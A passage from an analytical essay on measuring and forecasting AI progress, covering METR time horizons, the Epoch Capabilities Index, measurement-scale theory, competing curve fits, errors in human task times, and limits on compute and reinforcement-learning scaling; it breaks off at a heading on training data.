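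Such a close match is partly luck, since the uncertainty intervals for GPT-4's ECI score and Opus 4.6's horizon are wide. But other evidence supports the relationship. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, found that a straight line relating Anthropic's version of the index to the logarithm of the horizon explained more than 99% of the variation.

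Opus 4.6 looks like a much bigger advance on the time-horizon chart than on the ECI chart. It added 426 minutes to Opus 4.5's horizon, more than the 293 minutes AI had gained in its entire history before then. In ECI points, the same step was about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds it implausible that one version update was a bigger advance than everything before it, and concludes that capability is not proportional to the time horizon.

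The ECI approach also produces results that people find odd. In the paper that introduced the method, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by it. Lewis notes that the later step was about 30 times as large when measured in hours.

The charts match because METR's success curve has nearly the same formula as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of the human working time as the task's difficulty. A steady gain in ability therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* found that a model's plain success rate on METR's main set of tasks is enough to predict the trend. Lewis estimates that every extra 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, so raising the success rate from 50%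 to 68% would multiply it by eight.

Lewis suspects that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI. When a task gets slightly harder, people may need several times as long to do it, and psychologists often model completion times this way. The length of a task would then depend on who does it. METR found, for example, that its engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

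### Order, equal steps and a true zero

Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, gives a more exact way to state the problem. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much an analyst can change the numbers without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes this classification as widely accepted. Three of Stevens's scale types matter here.

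| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Strongest claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | B is better than A | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | The step from B to C is twice the step from A to B | Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | B is twice A | Kelvin, length, duration |

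Saying that one model is twice as capable as another, or that capability grows by a constant factor, only makes sense on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. For example, the numbers double at each step from 10 to 20 to 40 °C. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 104 degrees, which rise by 36% and then 53%, because the two scales have their zeros at different temperatures.

An interval scale still supports many claims about growth. A straight line in Celsius is also straight in Fahrenheit, so analysts can tell steady warming from accelerating warming. They can also say that one rise in temperature was twice another, since rises of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equal rises of 18 and 36 degrees Fahrenheit.

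*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scores like the ECI's as interval measurements. Epoch AI interprets its index the same way, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. Ratios between scores on an interval scale are not meaningful, so the index cannot show that capability doubles.

### Where the ECI gets its equal steps

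Lewis doubts that the ECI supports even claims about equal steps, because the steps depend on the sigmoid that Epoch AI assumes. Take a test with difficulty 1 and slope 1. Models with capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Now define u as e^capability and v as e^difficulty. The formula becomes

score = u / (u + v)

and gives exactly the same four scores. But u takes the values 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so capability now grows exponentially. No test result could favour one version over the other, because they make identical predictions. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on testing AI, reports the general result from psychometrics: any increasing transformation of the estimated ability gives an equally valid model.

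The paper also reports the opposing view, that the odds of a correct answer are a meaningful quantity. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which here equals u/v. Doubling u therefore doubles the odds on any test with a slope of 1, and a model with u at zero would always fail. This definition gives "twice as capable" a meaning and makes steady gains on the ECI exponential growth. It doesn't work when tests have different slopes, as the ECI's benchmarks do, because doubling u quadruples the odds on a test with a slope of 2. Lewis adds that a model with twice the odds of answering mathematics questions is not necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

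Ho and colleagues chose a sigmoid and a single capability number for simplicity, and acknowledged that one number cannot fully describe a model. According to Lewis, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted their data about equally well. Using the line instead of the sigmoid would probably change the gaps between individual models but not the broad trend. It would be more serious if each benchmark had a curve of its own shape, because the data would then determine little more than the order of the models.

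Benchmarks also change over time because their designers want to distinguish the newest models from one another. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. In METR's task set, roughly the easiest quarter consists of brief software actions, while most of the rest are longer tasks with many steps. Progress appears to speed up at about the point where models finish the easy quarter. The acceleration that both charts show around 2024 might therefore come from the tests, though Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's formula is meant to account for differences in slope, so steeper benchmarks need not distort the scores.

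Sometimes even the order of models is unclear. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, compares a model that solves 40% of the easier problems in a mathematics benchmark and 20% of the hardest with one that solves 60% and 5%. Which one is better at mathematics depends on how much the hard problems should count. The post says two of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to show this pattern. *CurveShift* (2026) tested whether a rise in a single ability could explain the progress between the periods before and after reasoning models. It found that the way success varies with difficulty had changed, even after allowing for such a rise.

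### How hard a longer task is for an AI

Human working time has a meaning outside the test, which should make METR's scale less arbitrary. In October 2026 Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs to examine how well that time indicates how hard a task is for an AI.

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with

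log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ t)

where a is the AI's ability, b is the same for all AIs, t is the human time and f is a flexible curve that may rise at different speeds in different places. If f is a straight line, the formula is a version of METR's own. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. For an AI, a task that takes a person half an hour was on average hardly harder than one that takes two minutes.

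Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor therefore does not add the same amount of difficulty each time. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of human time adds 1 point of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.1. Going from 3 minutes to 30 then takes 0.33 points of extra ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3. An AI that gained one point a year would need four months for the first tenfold increase and more than three years for the second. Its time horizon would seem to surge and then stall, even though its ability rose steadily.

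Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. It was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and the strongest AIs' success curves barely changed. So the flat stretch casts more doubt on comparisons that cross 2023 and 2024 than on growth since then.

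They do not dispute the exponential trend. However, when they rescaled the ability scores a to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may in effect plot a steadily rising ability score on an axis labeled in hours. This is good evidence for Lewis's claim that the time horizon and the ECI show the same thing.

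Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than the 30 hours in their data. This matters for the forecast that growth will become faster than exponential, which assumes that a second month of work is easier than a second day. In their terms, f would flatten out for long tasks. If it does, the horizon could grow much faster while the underlying ability rose no faster than before.

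### Claims that survive a change of scale

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that it does not need to measure capability in general. A commenter on Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, argued that a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take an expert two hours is a very specific ability, whereas an ECI score is useful only for comparisons. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, though sceptical of most benchmark trends, also counts time horizons among the more natural measures. The reply is strong but limited, because a doubling of the horizon is a fact about tasks and hours that holds whether or not capability doubled.

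However, time horizons measured in hours apply more narrowly than they seem to. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR-style horizons to mathematical programming puzzles and concluded that the results depend on the human baseline and the type of task. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found little connection between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and whether AI succeeds at them. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether working time can measure every kind of difficulty, citing the examples of digging a canal across Mexico by hand and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine.

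Another reply is that many forecasts predict when a model will reach a named threshold, and changing the scale does not change that date. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, for example, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in 20 months. At 3.9 ECI points per doubling, the same forecast is a straight line that rises 13 points a year and covers the required 22 points in the same 20 months. Some other claims also do not depend on the scale. If models stop improving, the line is flat on every scale. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-4o about ten weeks after GPT-4o's release, and that gap is the same whatever units the index uses. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, says that science has little use for observations whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

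But the forecaster still has to choose which line to extend, and that choice depends on the scale. The horizon went from about 5 hours to about 40 in the year to November 2026. A straight line in hours adds 35 hours a year and reaches 2,000 hours in 56 years, while a straight line on a log scale reaches it in 20 months. Forecasters usually defend their choice of axis on the grounds that the trend has so far been straight on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that this could work even if someone had warped the axis to make the trend straight. A forecaster can test that on any fixed scale by checking how well the method has predicted later results. Lewis accepts extrapolation to a threshold but points out that someone still has to show that a horizon of 2,000 hours, or an ECI of 200, would mean what the forecaster says it means.

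Forecasts are safer when they use quantities with natural units, such as operations of training compute, dollars of revenue or the number of tasks that models complete. These quantities have a true zero, so a constant growth factor is well defined. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services from an arbitrary capability score, but the score's zero and unit do not affect the index. Lewis thinks economic measures are probably the least bad summary of progress, because what customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them.

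However, these quantities measure what goes into AI or what people get out of it, and they can grow at different rates. Revenue, for instance, could double because more people use an unchanged model. A forecaster who finds constant exponential growth in one of these series therefore needs separate evidence to extend the conclusion to the others.

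## Whether the data can tell the curves apart

Even if forecasters agree on a scale, the measurements so far only partly show which curve fits best. Most do not fit a single straight line from 2023 onwards, because progress sped up at around the time reasoning models arrived. The measurements are too few and too noisy to show whether growth since then has been exponential, is still accelerating or has begun to slow.

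### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran the most systematic comparison, fitting eight curves to each of four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. One curve was a single straight line, one was a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one was a line that could change slope at a date the software chose. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola. None of the eight had a ceiling, so the comparison did not test the sigmoid.

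Flexible curves usually fit past data better than simple ones even when they forecast worse, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data not used to fit them. For the METR series, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated the process to the end of the series. This method, expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who updates with each release. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

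On three of the four series, the pair of straight lines did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single line did best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted that test's conditions, which are five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

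On METR's series, two straight lines mean exponential growth at two different rates, so the result slightly favours a trend break over continuous acceleration. Several upward-bending curves also predicted individual series well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

Cross-validation also can't remove hindsight from the choice of curves. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, but a forecaster in January 2024 would not have known to draw a second line. The three series that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one acceleration than to independent confirmations.

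### Four trends that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) asked a narrower question, using only METR's results. Moss gave each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rose with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but tasks of the same length could differ in difficulty. Moss modelled ability over time in four ways: as a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. The Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible values for each unknown and used the data to narrow it.

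All four trends fitted about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives Moss's average dates and 95% intervals for a 50% chance of success.

| Trend in ability | Month-long tasks | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
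| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts differ by ten months for month-long tasks and by 31 months for the longer ones. Moss chose 125 years as a possible threshold for an AI that could automate coding in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

The "month" here seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not a working month of 167. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 would reach 167 hours around September 2027 and 730 hours around June 2028. Only the June 2028 date is near the linear forecast.

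Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the range Moss had assumed, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law could have curved upwards or downwards, and it curved upwards. That counts against a gradual slowdown of that form, but not against slowing in general, since the curve with a ceiling fitted just as well.

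Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, replied that METR had results going back to 2019, and guessed that only a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then added the older models and still found little difference between the four trends, but the older results introduced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fit well. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding of a break and suggests that adding old data does little to reveal the shape of growth after the break.

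The time horizon reported in November 2026, about a working week, does not show which curve is right either. Extending Moss's linear trend back from September 2028 gives about 21 hours for November 2026, half the reported figure. This is some evidence for a faster curve, but a factor of two is a normal error for a single horizon estimate, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

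Moss also claimed that METR overstated what models can do with 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on whether an 80% horizon refers to a typical task of a given length or to one picked at random. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, a 95% chance on an easier one and a 20% chance on a harder one. Its average success rate across the three is 65%, so it would reach 80% on randomly picked tasks only if they were shorter.

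For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Moss put it at 21 minutes for typical tasks and 48 seconds for random ones.

Kwa answered that METR's method was already closer to the random-task definition, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, hard or easy. For one of the newest models, METR estimated a horizon of 42 minutes, compared with Moss's 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model with the random-task definition and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans for real differences in difficulty, which would make the hard tasks look harder than they are. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

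The 80% horizon therefore remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but this uncertainty mostly affects its level. Using the random-task definition delays Moss's forecast for month-long tasks by 20 months on the linear trend and 11 months on the quadratic one, but it doesn't help to choose between the two trends.

### Errors in the human times

Moss treated METR's human times as exact and warned that this made the intervals too narrow. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a failed eight-hour attempt is evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3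 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed in any of these variations.

These results partly answer Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, since testers who were unusually fast or slow at everything would not distort the growth rate. But ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and growth would be faster than it looks. For example, METR's horizons doubled six times in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. If the long tasks should have been recorded as twice as long and the short ones are right, the horizons doubled seven times, or every 2.6 months instead of every 3.

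METR has examined an error that works in the opposite direction. In a March 2026 note, Barry estimated that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks METR rates as longest are disproportionately ones whose length it has overestimated, just as the top scores in an exam include some lucky ones. Models that solve these tasks therefore get too much credit.

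Barry estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, recording how far the horizons moved and extrapolating back to a version with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though Barry stressed that the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. The noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it may have bent only the end of the trend upwards.

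That is enough to create an apparent acceleration. METR's published horizons rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 in about two and a half months, a doubling time of just under two months. If the published figure for Opus 4.5 and the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 are right, the doubling time is nearly four months, close to the average since 2023.

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) defends the long-run trend. Kwa argues there that METR's tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so even an error that grows with length would hardly change the doubling time. The range over a single year is much smaller, and Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could have misjudged the acceleration of 2025 because of the untimed long tasks.

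### Few tasks and few models

More than half of METR's tasks are much shorter than the horizons of recent models, so they contribute little to estimates of those horizons. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. METR's curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It failed all of the six or so tasks between two and four hours.

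A few tasks can also have a large effect on the estimates at the top of the range. When Barry removed the tasks that METR has published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to about seven hours, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks that the model did well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. When Barry instead replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

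Running each task several times does not make up for the shortage of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than one run of each of six tasks.

METR's January 2026 update also had results from only 11 models that were at the frontier when they came out. A straight line through those points has two adjustable numbers, Moss's quadratic has three and the curve with a ceiling has four. With so few points, one unusually good or bad result near the end can change which curve looks best. METR has little data on how quickly doublings get easier, and Kwa notes that changing this one setting can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

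The public series also leaves out unreleased models, because METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public. It skips some public models too, for lack of time. In August 2026 its chart had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's 11-week review of Anthropic covered three internal models that were better than any public one. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up there.

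Missing models can hide an acceleration because METR plots models by release date. Suppose the horizon of a company's best internal model doubles every 3.6 months, and the delay before release grows from two months to five over one year. The models released that year represent only nine months of progress, so the public chart shows a doubling time of 4.8 months. Growth inside the company could be exponential, or even accelerating, while the public series appears to slow.

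### When the curves would separate

How long forecasters would have to wait to tell two curves apart depends on which curves they are comparing. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. In one column the doubling time stays constant, and in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the original *AI 2027* forecast.

| Months later | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Ratio |
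|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 hours | 133 hours | 1.05 |
| 12 | 400 hours | 580 hours | 1.4 |
| 18 | 1,280 hours | 3,800 hours | 3 |
| 24 | 4,100 hours | 55,000 hours | 14 |

After six months, the period over which Epoch AI judged its curves, the two forecasts differ by only 5%, far less than the error in any horizon. The gap reaches a factor of two after about 15 months (four doublings at the constant rate) and a factor of four after about 19 months (five and a half doublings). A single horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so it would probably take five or six more doublings before one model's result could distinguish the curves. Measuring several models on the same tasks would shorten the wait, since the errors they share cancel out.

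Those measurements need tasks that take people many months. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the longer tasks in METR's November update are estimates. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 1,280-hour task would cost $64,000 and take nearly eight months of full-time work. At the constant rate in the table, the models' horizon would double twice in that time, so METR will probably keep estimating the human times for the longest tasks. Random errors in the estimates partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long tasks doesn't. If METR overestimated the times for all the long tasks by a factor of three, a constant rate would look like the accelerating curve after 18 months.

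Registering forecasts in advance would help with a different problem, the freedom to choose a curve after seeing the results. A useful forecast would name the curve, the growth rate, the set of tasks and the date. The graph that circulated with *AI 2027* came close. As a commenter on tdo's page pointed out, its accelerating line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 managed 25 minutes in August, and METR's figure for one of the best models at the end of the year was 42 minutes. These results are strong evidence against that line, but they do not rule out a gentler acceleration.

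## Whether compute and data can keep growing at a steady rate

Measurements of AI performance don't settle whether it improves at a constant exponential rate, so forecasters also look at the computing power and data that go into the models. Defenders of a constant rate suppose that the time horizon has grown steadily because these inputs have. If so, the time horizon should grow more slowly when growth in the inputs slows.

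### How fast the inputs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in all. The cost of a training run has grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute, so developers got most of the increase by spending more and a smaller part by using better chips.

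Better algorithms add to this. Epoch AI's older estimate is that they cut the compute needed to a third each year, which would make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) inferred a factor of 3.5 from METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. The compute trend is also less certain than it looks, because outsiders have little data on closed models after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

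### Limits on time, chips, power and money

Developers have increased compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On that trend, runs would reach nine months around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

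The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of them. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, as its data centres grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts and its chips improved. The world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025.

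OpenAI could outgrow the industry because it started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the top two had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's stock. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double each year, even as chips improved. That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling it every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Without that speed-up, it does not expect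 progress to stop, since constant spending would still add chips every year.

Single sites grow more slowly because of power and construction limits. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The largest one known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. On those plans, the computing power of the largest site would grow a little more than twofold a year. Anthropic's share prospectus lists delayed power connections, legal challenges and chip shortages among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

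Money has not held Anthropic back so far. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that its five largest compute contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that if the company bought $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026)). A company that plans for tenfold revenue growth and gets fivefold would fail, so a cautious one buys less compute than its own forecasts would justify.

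Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, so developers have already settled much of their compute growth for 2027. Growth from 2028 on is less certain. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028, compared with the 5 gigawatts implied by the trend since 2022. Once companies each run about 10 gigawatts, the commenter expects pretraining compute to grow not much faster than chip performance per dollar. That currently improves 49% a year, a rate at which compute would double every 21 months.

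### Frontier models that used little compute

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, and many with much less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said some of these models had advanced the frontier and many recent gains came from better algorithms.

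These numbers are well below the trend. Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Fivefold growth a year from then gives about 4 × 10^27 by mid-2026, some 40 times Anthropic's upper figure. xAI's Grok 3 had already passed 10^26 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10^26.

So a new model generation does not need a fixed multiple of the last one's compute. There were earlier signs of this. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was focusing on the later stages of training, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). However, Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN,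 pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. So the models that advanced capabilities most could still owe much of their lead to size.

A model with a small final training run can also have taken a great deal of compute to develop, because developers use most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers.

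At the prices and chip efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, 10^26 operations cost $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so it would cost more. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, almost five times the $1.2 billion it spent a year earlier, even though most models stayed small. If any input to Anthropic's progress grew at a steady rate, it was the total research budget and not the size of a training run.

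### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast on total research compute. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve faster when developers spend more compute on experiments. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Within the model, that is possible only if the horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, which gives

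growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + δ) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and δ is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises when experimental compute rises by 1%. Their estimates are 0.454 for γ and, from earlier work on OpenAI, 0.95 for δ. Together these give 0.89, so the horizon grows almost as fast as compute. If compute growth falls by half, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, the growth rate of the horizon falls by half too.

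They tested one part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in size, so any difference in horizon should come from compute. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. The flattening shrank when they accounted for Meta having trained its large and small models on the same amount of text. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the test decisive.

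The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The time horizon at 50% reliability then reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend. Later milestones have longer delays because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening suggests they might, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

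The model treats experimental compute as the bottleneck in research and leaves out researchers, human or artificial, so it rules out AI systems quickly improving their own software without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the model, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. They did not model AI systems that do research.

The best models reached a time horizon of one working week in November 2026, ahead of the forecast. At one doubling every seven months, a working week would come about 14 months before a working month, or around 2028 even without a slowdown. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach a working month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The claim that horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth is still untested, because the companies' compute growth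 has not yet slowed.

### The one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Under the same formula, steady growth in inputs explains the old pace of progress much better than the recent one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, raising 15 to the power 0.454 gives a horizon that grows 3.4-fold a year, or doubles every 6.8 months, which is almost exactly METR's original seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 32, about ten times what Epoch AI estimated.

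The scale-up of reinforcement learning (RL) could have supplied some of the missing factor, but only while RL's share of compute was small. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and spends one on RL. Each year it quadruples its total compute and wants to multiply its RL compute by 20, but it needs at least half of the total for other things.

| Year | Total compute | RL compute | RL share | Growth in RL |
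|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 20× |
| 2 | 1,600 | 400 | 25% | 20× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 50% | 8× |
| 4 | 25,600 | 12,800 | 50% | 4× |

In year 3, another 20-fold increase would need 8,000 units, more than the developer owns. From year 4 onwards, RL can grow only as fast as the total. Raising RL's share from 1% to 50% gave the developer 50 times as much RL compute as a constant share would have, and it cannot repeat that gain. In general, a stage with share s reaches its maximum share m after ln(m/s) / ln(g/G) years, where g is the stage's yearly growth factor and G is the total's. In the example, that is 2.4 years.

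The January 2026 forecast on LessWrong that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 relies on this arithmetic. In that forecast, the doubling time returns to about seven months, and 2027 is the first full year at the old rate. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings. Models would keep that gain after the slowdown, but their horizons would grow at the earlier rate again.

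By November 2026 METR's series showed no such return. This does not refute the forecast, whose window runs to the end of 2027, but either the effect is late or something else masked it. Faster pretraining progress may have masked it, since OpenAI's loss figures show that its pretraining began to improve quickly again during 2026. RL may also still have had room to grow. If less than 10^26 operations covered both pretraining and RL for most Claude models, a tenfold larger RL run would have needed at most 10^27. At the prices and chip efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for RL, that many operations cost roughly $2 billion to $17 billion. Anthropic could have afforded the low end of that range out of its 2026 research spending, but probably not the high end. A developer can expand RL by taking compute from experiments as well as pretraining, so the limit on RL depends on the whole budget. Developers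 do not publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the one-off gain remains.

### Whether developers are running out of text

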